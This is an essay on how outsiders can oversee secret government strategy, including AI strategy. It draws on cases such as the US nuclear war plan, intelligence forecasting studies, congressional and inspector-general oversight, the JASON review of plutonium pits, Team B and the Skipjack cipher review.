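In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks uses the phrase "double black box" for what happens when a government uses hard-to-explain AI systems inside institutions that outsiders can't easily see. Classification keeps the public from learning why officials made a decision, and officials who relied on an AI system may not fully know why themselves.

The extract from her book describes how this affects the people who are supposed to catch errors. A government lawyer can ask a human analyst what the analyst considered, but may be unable to find out which data a contractor used to train a model, or whether those data were collected illegally. Engineers may make policy choices, such as which kind of error matters more, without training in law or policy. Few officials understand AI well enough to question them. Numerous officials freely admitted to the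 staff of a congressionally created commission on AI that they didn't understand basic concepts. Deeks worries that the small group who do understand may fall into groupthink. She also worries that nobody will know whom to blame for an algorithm's mistake when secrecy already makes it hard to tell which agency acted.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, broadly agrees and adds that some military AI systems may run in the background all day, so there may be no single decision to review.

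Human advisers are opaque too, and often give reasons that they thought of afterwards, but an AI model is easier to test. A tester with access to the model and enough time can ask it the same question a thousand times, or change one fact and see whether the answer changes, which would be impractical with a person. A critic with a security clearance can read what the model recommended, but she can't tell whether the recommendation was any good unless she or somebody she trusts has also tested the model.

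### The nuclear war plan

Historians can now study these mechanisms in a strategy that was about as secret as any government has had. In 1960 the American armed forces combined their separate nuclear war plans into a Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which had its own secrecy category, "Extremely Sensitive Information". The National Security Archive's documents show that a full first strike would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. A smaller retaliatory strike would have sent 1,706 weapons to 725 targets. Both target lists included at least 130 cities. The historian Fred Kaplan, who saw some of the papers in 1981, found an estimate that the full force would kill 285 million people.

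President Eisenhower sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to find out how the planners worked. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, written after three days of briefings in November 1960, called the plan the best that could be expected in the circumstances and advised putting it into effect. It also recommended starting a review of the planners' instructions and methods before they wrote the next plan.

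The planners had stressed how objective their work was and how much of it they did on computers. Kistiakowsky found that so many steps depended on human judgement that the calculations seemed "of very secondary importance", and that some uses of the computers might be unsound. Staff worked out two very important parts of the plan by machine and then redid them by judgement, so the machine results had no effect. This did little harm while the planners had weapons to spare, but he warned that applying the same method to a smaller force might produce "evidence" that the United States needed more weapons.

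Much of Kistiakowsky's memorandum is still secret, including three of his four numbered reasons for a review. A declassified history of the planning staff, obtained by the National Security Archive, supplies some of what is missing. Kistiakowsky thought the planners required such a high certainty of destruction that it might lead to overkill and inflated demands for weapons. They assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with one bomb of about 22 kilotons.

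The effects of such rules multiply. Suppose one weapon has a 70% chance of destroying its target. Two weapons then have a 91% chance, three have 97%, and four have 99%. Raising the required confidence from 90% to 99% therefore doubles the number of weapons from two to four. If planners also treat three targets separately when one explosion would destroy them all, they will assign twelve weapons instead of four.

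Something similar had happened by the 1980s. Franklin Miller and Gil Klinger, two young Defense Department officials, examined the plan under President Reagan, according to the Carnegie Endowment's 2020 review of Kaplan's book *The Bomb*. Klinger drew a circle with a fifty-mile radius around Moscow and counted 689 weapons aimed inside it, many with a yield of more than a megaton. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* explains how the number got so high. Planners had given separate instructions to destroy a factory, a ministry headquarters and a railway yard, although a single weapon could have reached all three. They also assigned several weapons to each target to be confident of destroying it. Kistiakowsky's memorandum shows that planners in 1960 already knew how to choose an aiming point that covered neighbouring targets.

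The larger review took two years and ended in March 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported that the plan then covered about 8,500 targets and about 12,000 weapons. A small team of senior Pentagon civilians cut well over 1,000 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000. Nukestrat's *The Phoenix Study* puts the reduction at 2,500. About 1,000 of the targets were in eastern European countries that were no longer enemies. But some of the others had been doubtful all along, such as unmanned reserve command posts and spare airstrips. The planners had also assigned four or more weapons to certain valuable targets. Kistiakowsky had pointed out the same fault in 1960.

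Secrecy helps to explain why. In an interview broadcast by WVPE, a public radio station, Kaplan said that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and most of the planning, acted independently under very high classification, and that even staff of the Joint Chiefs in Washington couldn't see its work clearly. The National Security Archive has found no mention of the SIOP in the press before December 1973. In 1981 the Navy opened files that let Kaplan and another historian describe the first plan in detail, then reclassified the files before either had published.

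Officials' interests mattered at least as much. Strategic Air Command had an office devoted to protecting its weapons and budget, according to the Strategy Bridge, and a longer list of targets helped it argue for more weapons. For decades the Pentagon also added targets as the factories delivered warheads. Officials who gained from a fault could keep it in place, and secrecy made it harder for anyone else to check what they were doing.

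But many insiders objected to how destructive the first plan was. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) recounts criticism from top commanders and White House scientists. Eisenhower said that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", and the incoming defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was appalled by it. The first revision under McNamara offered more options but remained massively destructive. These critics had access and competence, and some outranked the planners, yet they failed to change the basic design, perhaps because the planners could always answer a broad objection with technical detail that a busy president had no time to check.

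The later review succeeded partly because Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, backed it and spent time on the details, and partly through lucky timing, as the Cold War was ending and budgets were shrinking. Military leaders had asked for the review themselves. The Los Angeles Times reported that criticism from Congress, academics and the press had also created pressure to examine how planners chose targets. By then outsiders had been able to read about the SIOP for more than fifteen years. We can't know how much sooner the change would have come if they had been able to do so from 1961, but they couldn't have pressed for it while they didn't know the plan existed.

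### How accurate secret forecasts are

Mandel and Barnes give good reason to doubt that people who work in secret are usually wrong, as the nuclear case might suggest. They scored 1,514 forecasts written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's intelligence assessment unit. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the division checked what had happened.

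Mandel and Barnes measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f*ᵢ is the probability the analyst gave event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

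The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. They would have scored 0.240 if they had given every event the same probability, equal to the overall frequency with which the events occurred. Their forecasts were on the right side of even odds 94% of the time. Mandel and Barnes also rated their calibration as very good. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 75% chance, three-quarters of them happen, and the same holds for other probabilities. The analysts' probabilities were on average about 13 percentage points off that standard, mostly because they were too cautious. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes showed that using a fixed formula to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1 would have cut the error to about 4 points.

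They left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous. When they added these back with partial marks, the score rose only to 0.090. Separately, they added forecasts that used words like "could" instead of numbers, treated each as 50%, and got 0.097. The result doesn't seem to depend on leaving out either group.

Secrecy evidently didn't stop these analysts from thinking well. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability helped, since the analysts had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical colleagues. But the study covers one small unit, which was unusual in writing its forecasts as numbers. Those forecasts looked about a year ahead at most, while an AI strategy may depend on what a rival can build in five years. The study also didn't compare the analysts with outsiders answering the same questions, so it can't show whether secret information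 made the analysts more accurate.

From 2011, the US intelligence community's research agency paid university teams to forecast world events in a tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports results from the first two years, when 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Their skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Open-minded people who knew about politics did better, as did those who had training in probability or worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons.

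In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported a claim that the best of these volunteers had beaten intelligence analysts with access to secret data by about 30%. On the Brier score, that would mean, for example, scoring 0.14 when the analysts scored 0.20. Many people have since cited the figure as proof that secrets are worth very little.

The forecasting researchers Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argued in 2022 that the comparison was unfair. The university team combined its members' forecasts with a carefully tuned algorithm. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast, and this market apparently had little trading. When the outside forecasters also used a prediction market, the two groups did about equally well. Much of the 30% gap may therefore have come from how the forecasts were combined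 rather than from better judgement.

Even a tie counts against the view that only people with clearances can judge world events, because the analysts had secret information and the volunteers didn't. But the organisers needed questions with clear public answers within months, such as whether a leader would lose office, and newspapers cover such questions well. They cover a rival's unreleased AI models far less well, so secret reports could be much more useful on that subject.

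## Legislators, auditors and inspectors with clearances

The law gives some critics a way to read a secret strategy. In the United States, they include members of congressional committees, auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), inspectors general inside departments, and members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small body that reviews counterterrorism programs. None of them wrote the strategy, and their freedom to criticize it varies widely.

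| Body | What it may see | Who can remove its members | What it may publish | What happens if officials ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and armed services committees | What the executive hands over, or what a law or subpoena forces out | Party leaders and voters | Unclassified reports; secrets only after a formal vote | They can cut money, hold up nominees or write a demand into law |
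| GAO | Most agency records, though it can't sue for those on foreign intelligence | Congress, for stated reasons | Versions without the sensitive parts | The agency owes Congress a written reply within 180 days |
| Inspectors general | Everything in their agency, unless its head blocks a sensitive review | The president | Short public summaries | They list unfinished recommendations twice a year |
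| Oversight board | Records on counterterrorism | The president, though former members dispute this | Unclassified reports | It can complain to Congress |

### What the committees know about AI

Members of Congress need no clearance, because their election makes them eligible to see secrets, but their staff do. By law the president must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. This duty less clearly covers a presidential directive on AI, because the directive sets policy and presidents have often treated such directives as their own papers. As is normal, the White House addressed NSPM-11 only to executive branch officials, fifteen in all, so a committee probably has to ask for the annex.

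No committee appears to have confirmed publicly that it has read either annex. This is only weak evidence that none has, since the intelligence committees do most of their work in private. But legislators can acknowledge reading a secret directive without revealing its contents, and they have done so before.

In August 2026, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained about the tests of AI models in a letter to six officials. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) reproduces the letter and its nine questions in full. The senators asked what standard makes a model a national security risk, who decides, how a company can appeal, and whether independent experts may take part in the benchmarking. They also asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak,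 a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, from a capability too dangerous to release. They understood the secret concern behind June's restriction on Anthropic to have been a narrow jailbreak. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

The senators' letter doesn't mention anyone refusing to show them the voluntary framework, which officials finished at about the same time. Warner's question about who makes the decisions suggests that he hadn't read a document explaining it, though he may have wanted the answer on the public record. MeriTalk noted that week that the administration had not said publicly who had seen the framework. Two months later, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators, who may also have signed the earlier letter, had written to ask how much industry had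 influenced the text.

All these senators belonged to the minority party. Minority members can't convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as The Next Web pointed out about a similar letter from House Democrats. A legal duty to inform Congress may not help much either. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) told the acting intelligence director that his agencies were violating several laws that require them to keep Congress informed about foreign threats to the midterm elections. The dispute wasn't about AI, but it shows that when an agency misses a required report, someone with power still has to be willing to act.

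Overseers' expertise is patchy. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and few committee aides have built or tested an AI model. Aides get some of their knowledge from the companies that build the models. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held separate classified briefings for House committee staff on their latest models and what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The companies know their models better than anyone, but they also have a commercial interest in how Congress understands the danger.

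A legislator who finds a mistake may be unable to explain it publicly. The Senate's rules allow its intelligence committee to vote to release a secret, but if the president objects, the full Senate has to decide. Neither chamber appears to have ever published a secret over a president's objection. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for reading secrets aloud in Congress, but their colleagues can remove them from the committee. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law. He couldn't tell them what the interpretation was, and they learned it from a leak two years later.

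Congress has more success when it puts its questions into the yearly defence and intelligence acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the 2026 defence act's subtitle on AI. The act's reporting duties include the notices of autonomous weapons waivers and the January 2027 report on future AI. Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to use these yearly acts to oversee military AI, and Nguyen would write much of NSPM-11 into them, including money for independent evaluation. But in February 2026 Congress put a new reporting requirement for the intelligence director in a classified annex to a spending act. The public can learn of this requirement from an inspector general's unclassified report.

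### The directive that Congress could not read

President Trump reportedly signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) in August 2018. It set out how the Pentagon could approve offensive cyber operations, and it let the defence secretary authorise some urgent ones himself. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Armed Services Committee asked for the memo repeatedly, in writing and at public hearings. The administration wouldn't hand it over, although both leaders were cleared to see classified information and were responsible for overseeing the operations. Jim Langevin, who chaired the subcommittee on cyber defence, told reporters he couldn't recall Congress ever being denied such a significant document, according to Roll Call's *House to Trump* (2019).

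Senators were more relaxed. Mike Rounds, the Republican chairman of the corresponding Senate subcommittee, said he was "very comfortable" with the briefings he had received. Joe Manchin, its senior Democrat, was asked twice whether he had seen the directive and both times said he'd had some briefings. A good briefing can be easier to understand than a legal text, but the people who give it choose what to include, and a listener who hasn't seen the document can't tell what they left out.

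The House voted in July 2019 to demand the directive, and the requirement became law that December. Input's *The White House is broadening the country's use of cyber weaponry* reports that an unnamed official then claimed the rules had been available all along and "no one took us up on it", but it gives no detail of how or when they were available. The claim is hard to reconcile with months of written requests. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs bill easing congressional oversight of cyber policy*, a House aide said the new law would stop the White House from claiming it had no statutory duty to share such documents.

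Lawmakers had read the directive by March 2020. Langevin said in MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy* that getting access had taken more than 17 months, and that after reading the directive he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place. The secret policy was better than he had feared, and the White House could have eased his suspicion more than a year earlier by letting him read it. If he had found a serious fault instead, the Pentagon would already have been operating under a flawed policy for all that time.

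The law covers documents on military operations in cyberspace, so it would probably cover the part of an AI annex that ordered the Pentagon to break into a rival's data centre. It probably would not cover the rest of the annex, such as an estimate of the rival's progress or a plan for export controls, and a committee that wanted those parts might have to fight for them again.

### The Iraq estimate

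Getting the document to Congress doesn't help if hardly anyone reads it. In the autumn of 2002, as the Bush administration sought authority to invade Iraq, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons. These estimates are the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgements. The agencies wrote this one, which was more than ninety pages long, in about three weeks, and judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program.

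One of the main pieces of evidence was a purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's best centrifuge engineers, thought the tubes probably had another purpose. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes and also doubted that the nuclear program had restarted. The estimate's summary mentioned these dissents briefly, but the technical argument appeared much later in the document.

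Any senator could read the whole document in a secure room. In 2004 the Washington Post, citing aides who guarded the copies, reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. More senators later said they had read it, so the exact number is uncertain. A public version released a week before the vote said that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but omitted that these included the people who knew most about centrifuges.

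In September, three weeks before Congress voted, the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group led by the physicist David Albright, published a paper arguing that the tubes were not clear evidence of a centrifuge program. The Washington Post covered the dispute on an inside page. Albright's criticism drew partly on government experts who disagreed with the CIA, so it did not come entirely from outside. After the invasion, American inspectors found no revived nuclear program and concluded that Iraq's production of artillery rockets best explained the tubes.

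The legislators had access and power, and Albright had competence and independence, but they had little contact with each other. It is unclear whether the Senate would have voted differently if more members had read the estimate. Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, had read it and voted against the war, while others who said they had read it voted in favour. Political pressure was intense, and many members had other reasons for their vote. But a senator who had read both the estimate and Albright's paper would at least have known which agency to call.

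### GAO and the Pentagon's AI strategies

GAO is better placed to read the long version because its auditors hold clearances, work for Congress and can spend months on a review. GAO has also built some technical expertise. It set up a science and technology team in 2019 and later wrote a framework for auditing AI. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) makes an "AI-ready workforce" one of its five pillars, though that strategy is about GAO's own use of AI.

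GAO's most relevant work is *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a public version of a sensitive report it had issued the month before. The auditors compared nine of the Pentagon's AI strategies and plans, including the 2018 strategy, with a list of what a comprehensive strategy should contain. They found that the documents didn't fully describe the money and other resources needed, or the risks of adopting AI. The Pentagon was also compiling an inventory of its AI projects for Congress, but had left out the classified ones.

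The Pentagon accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations, and GAO now counts six as implemented, a better record than most outside critics can hope for. However, one of the six called for a roadmap for a shared AI platform that the Pentagon later abandoned in favour of other systems. Another asked for more comprehensive strategies, and GAO closed it based on a 2023 strategy. The department has since adopted Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, whose public text compares the risks of moving too fast and too slowly without estimating either. The last recommendation, to settle which parts of the department are responsible for what, is still open. Officials told GAO in August 2026 that they expected to finish by April 2027, five years after the report.

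This kind of review can establish that a strategy has no section on risk, but not whether the risk is 5% or 35%. GAO's later work on how departments buy AI is similarly practical, covering their methods and problems such as vendors who GAO says may be training their models on flawed data. The rules also keep auditors from seeing much of what they would need to go further. The president can prevent GAO from suing for records by designating them as foreign intelligence, and the intelligence agencies' own directive generally excludes their analysis, such as an estimate of how far China lags behind, from GAO's reviews.

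The June 2026 order on AI testing is a more promising subject. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. She is right about the text, but GAO's powers come from statute, so it doesn't need the order to give it a role. A committee could ask GAO to check whether officials apply the secret threshold consistently. The NSA might resist, but it would have a rather weak case for calling a test of an American company's product "foreign intelligence".

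### Inspectors inside the agencies

Inspectors general work inside an agency, so they are closer to its work than GAO is. They still choose most of their own investigations, and they report to both Congress and the agency's head. The head of an intelligence or defence agency can stop a review that touches sensitive operations or plans, but must then tell Congress why.

The NSA's inspectors have been trying to review the agency's use of AI for years. They announced an evaluation in August 2020 and dropped it in July 2021. Inside Defense reported that they restarted it a month later with the Pentagon's inspector general, this time to examine the use of AI in intercepting foreign communications. NSA Office of the Inspector General's *DoD IG and NSA IG Announce a Joint Evaluation* (2021) confirms the joint review. Congress then ordered a separate audit in the intelligence act for fiscal 2023.

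The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) gives the only public result of that audit in one sentence: the NSA's governance of AI was "still evolving", and the agency could strengthen its oversight. The agency accepted the recommendations, which are not public. Congress had also told the inspectors to look for barriers to adopting AI faster, so the audit partly examined whether the NSA was being too cautious. Cleared committee members can presumably read the full audit, but the public cannot. The NSA had 228 open recommendations of all kinds at the time, on a list that begins with a report from March 2011.

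The public learns slightly more from other inspector general reports. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the Pentagon's AI office was overdue on some of the work it was supposed to develop. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) attributes several AI provisions in the 2026 intelligence act to the inspector's earlier discussions with Congress about AI in the intelligence director's office. If that account is fair, the inspector had real influence on the legislation.

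The law gives this inspector "direct access" to all the information he needs, however secret or compartmented. But the same report says his office can't get into most agencies' computer systems, so it has to ask for records, sometimes from a unit led by the person under investigation. The report warns of "opportunities for concealment or obstruction" and says substantive delays occurred between October 2025 and March 2026. An inspector who has this much trouble getting records would have more trouble examining an AI model that a contractor runs on a compartmented system he can't log in to.

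Independence has suffered most. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general by email. One was Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, who had announced the findings on the AI office two months earlier, though there is no sign that AI had anything to do with his dismissal. Trump had not given Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons that a 2022 law required. The government argued that the Constitution allows a president to remove such officials at will. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

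Their successors can still do good work. But an inspector who considers telling the president's appointees that their AI strategy rests on a bad assumption now knows that the notice rule provides little protection.

### The oversight board and the phone records

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board provides the best example of a cleared body testing a secret claim. In June 2013 the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Officials defended the NSA's surveillance by saying it had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar events. That figure also covered a separate program aimed at foreigners abroad, and only about a dozen of the cases involved the phone records.

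The board had the clearances to look at those cases. For each one, it asked what the phone records had added to what investigators already knew or could have learned by ordinary means. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case, the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a man who sent money to a Somali militant group. He wasn't plotting an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In most of the other cases, the records confirmed what the FBI had learned separately.

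The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that the program lacked a sound legal basis and should end. The two dissenters gave more weight to benefits that are hard to count, such as being able to rule out a domestic connection quickly. The board couldn't force anyone to act, but its report gave Congress and the public a checked answer to the government's main argument, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The leak mattered at least as much, because the program had been running for years and the board studied it only after the leak made it public.

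A cleared panel could check claims about an AI strategy in the same way. If officials said that early access to AI models had prevented twenty cyberattacks, the panel could examine each case and ask what defenders would have known without that access. This board would be poorly suited to reviewing much of the strategy, however, because its remit is counterterrorism and the annexes seem to be mainly about rival states. It did hold a public forum on the use of AI in counterterrorism in July 2024. One of its members, Edward Felten, was a Princeton computer scientist, so it had more technical competence than most oversight bodies.

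In January 2025 Trump removed Felten and another Democratic member, Travis LeBlanc. The chair was already due to leave, so the removals left the five-seat board with one member, a Republican. The Record reported that the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, though its staff could continue work the members had already approved.

The two men sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The statute doesn't say that the president needs a reason to remove a member, but Walton inferred that requirement from the board's purpose as an independent group of experts who review the executive. The government replied that Congress would have said so if it had wanted to limit the president's power. That July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's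 order while it considered the appeal. Members of Congress (2025) and the privacy scholar Peter Swire filed briefs supporting the removed board members.

Even an explicit protection from dismissal might not survive now. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026, allows the president to dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. A lawyer could still argue that the ruling doesn't cover the oversight board, because the board is purely advisory and regulates nobody, and because the court allowed an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day. In the meantime, a president who dislikes the board can leave it without a quorum by not nominating anyone.

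### Britain and Canada

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them, Parliament appoints them, and they may see secret material from MI5, MI6, the signals agency GCHQ and several other bodies. Ministers can withhold some of it. The prime minister also receives each report before publication and can remove passages that would damage the agencies' work. A prime minister can also delay a report. Boris Johnson received the committee's report on Russia in October 2019, before a general election, and the public didn't see it until July 2020.

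The committee does not appear to have published a report devoted to AI. UK AISI belongs to the science department and is not among the organisations the committee routinely oversees. The committee also has few staff. In 2025 its chairman, Lord Beamish, complained that it was badly short of resources and that the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees, controlled its staffing. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who supervises surveillance, offers a better model for technical help because he has a standing panel of scientists to advise him. However, he checks whether agencies use their powers lawfully and does not review strategy.

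Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, set up in 2019, can examine a subject across the whole government, whereas an American inspector general is usually limited to one department. It chooses its own reviews, and in early 2026 it told ministers that it was examining how Canada's security agencies use and govern AI. Its recommendations aren't binding, but it publishes much of its work, often with the government's replies. The law entitles it to any information a department holds, however highly classified, with the main exception of cabinet confidences, the papers in which ministers discuss and settle policy. The reviewers can therefore learn in detail how a spy agency used an AI system, but may never see the paper in which ministers decided to let the agency have it.

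## Outside experts who are given clearances

A government can also invite people who hold no office to read its secrets, judge them and return to their own work. A cleared panel can supply knowledge that few legislators or auditors have. Whoever sets up the panel must decide who picks its members, who writes the question it answers, what the members may read, who edits the public version, and who must reply to it.

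The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires an agency that creates a committee of outsiders to balance the membership between different points of view. A government official approves the agenda, and the agency can close meetings that deal with secrets. If a presidential advisory committee publishes a report, the president has a year to tell Congress what he will do about it or why he will do nothing. Most committees advise a department instead, and the act gives them no right to an answer. The act doesn't apply to committees that advise the CIA, and an agency can often avoid it by paying a contractor to run the panel.

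Members of a cleared panel sign nondisclosure agreements, so the agency's security staff check anything the members want to publish. A member who thinks the staff cut too much can resign in protest, but she can't tell the public what they cut.

### How long a plutonium core lasts

JASON is a group of several dozen scientists, mostly academics, that has advised the US government on technical questions since 1960. Members choose their own successors, which makes it hard for an agency to fill the group with allies. But the agency that wants a study chooses the topic and pays for the work through the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor.

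One of the group's most useful studies was about "pits", the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Plutonium's radioactivity slowly damages it, and the sooner pits wear out, the bigger the factory the country needs to replace them. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, the NNSA, had accepted a pit lifetime of 45 years, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that campaigns against new weapons plants. Under President George W. Bush, the agency proposed the Modern Pit Facility, a factory that would have made 125 to 450 pits a year, according to the Arms Control Association.

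Congress ordered a JASON review in the defence act for fiscal 2005. The two laboratories that design nuclear weapons were already working on classified studies of each type of pit, which took five years. The laboratories concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to an official announcement reproduced on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006). Thirteen JASON members then checked the science. The NNSA sent their study to Congress in November 2006, and Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) published a summary, *Pit Lifetime*. The study found that most types of pit had credible lifetimes of at least 100 years, and that the laboratories had proposed or begun fixes for the rest.

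Insiders therefore made most of the correction, raising the figure from 45 years to 85. JASON added another 15 years and provided a judgment from people who had little to gain from either answer.

The number of new pits the country needs each year depends heavily on how long pits last. Donald Cook, a former NNSA official, told Physics Today in *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* that the country would need about 40 a year even if every pit lasted a century. That implies a stockpile of about 4,000 weapons. If pits lasted only 45 years, the country would need 4,000 ÷ 45, or about 89 a year. Cook added that the actual rate would have to be higher for a while, because even the newest pits were about 30 years old and the factory would have to catch up.

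Congress cancelled the Modern Pit Facility in 2006. JASON's finding probably wasn't the main cause, since it arrived only at the end of that year, although legislators already knew that the 45-year figure was in doubt. The finding did more damage to the NNSA's next plan, to make 125 pits a year by 2030. Nuclear Watch could now quote the government's own reviewers against that plan, and the government never built the capacity.

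The question was easier to answer because scientists can measure how long a metal lasts, and the laboratories had the measurements. The 2006 answer still had critics. One told Physics Today that key questions about ageing remained open, and that Los Alamos researchers had since reinterpreted old underground tests in a way that might change the estimates. In 2019 JASON itself urged the government to restart production while doing more research.

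By then the government had a new plan to make 80 pits a year at two sites, one of which will cost more than $30 billion. JASON finished another study in March 2026, and its main result is the title of the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* interprets the study as showing little or no change since 2006, but acknowledges that JASON also recommended having some capacity to make pits in case problems appear. The 2006 finding has held up fairly well for twenty years, but the government still revived its plans for a factory, partly because planners also want pits for new weapons and as insurance.

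### Choosing critics for their views

In 1976 President Ford's outside intelligence advisers persuaded the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, to let three teams of outsiders read the secret evidence on Soviet forces and write estimates to compete with the agencies' own. Two teams had narrow technical subjects, missile accuracy and low-altitude air defence, and caused little dispute. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and had to judge what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve.

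Its report acknowledged that the organisers had picked members known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. No law prohibited this, because the CIA is exempt from the rule requiring balanced membership.

Team B got many details wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. It found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without listening for them, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. If a lack of evidence counts as a sign of a hidden weapon, no evidence could have shown the team that it was wrong. Team B thought the CIA's estimates were too mild, but in 1989 the agency found that for more than a decade it had overestimated how fast the Soviets were modernising their nuclear forces.

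Pipes defended the exercise for years afterwards. He said the team's job was to argue the case the agencies had neglected, so a mixed group would have defeated the purpose. The agencies had underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s, which was a good reason to look for an optimistic bias. The team's central claim about Soviet intentions was that CIA analysts assumed Soviet generals thought about deterrence as Americans did, when those generals were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Warsaw Pact documents that came out after the Cold War show plans for early and heavy use of nuclear weapons in Europe, but such plans are weak evidence that the Soviets wanted a war.

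Bush did not appoint a second team to argue that the CIA was too gloomy, or anyone neutral to judge between the two, which makes the argument for a one-sided team less convincing. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that the choice of members had reduced the value of the exercise. The team's conclusions leaked to the press within weeks, but the report stayed secret until 1992. For sixteen years, the public knew that outside experts had judged the threat to be worse than the CIA said, but could not read the argument about submarines.

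### Five reviewers and a secret cipher

In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted manufacturers to put the Clipper chip into telephones. The chip would encrypt calls, and two government agencies would hold keys so police with a court order could listen. It used Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had designed and kept secret, and many people suspected that the agency had left itself a back door.

The government's standards agency, NIST, invited eleven experts to examine Skipjack. They had to obtain a clearance and agree to speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) gives the conclusions of the five who accepted. The five reviewers saw no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years, or by finding a shortcut. They also found that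 its strength didn't depend on keeping the design secret.

An unsigned comment on the Interesting People mailing list asked whether any of the five was a cryptanalyst, someone who breaks ciphers for a living and knows how to "think dirty". This was unfair to Brickell, who had broken a well-known encryption scheme in the 1980s. But the six refusals did matter, because people who distrusted the NSA had the most reason to turn down its terms, and theirs was the approval that would have persuaded other sceptics.

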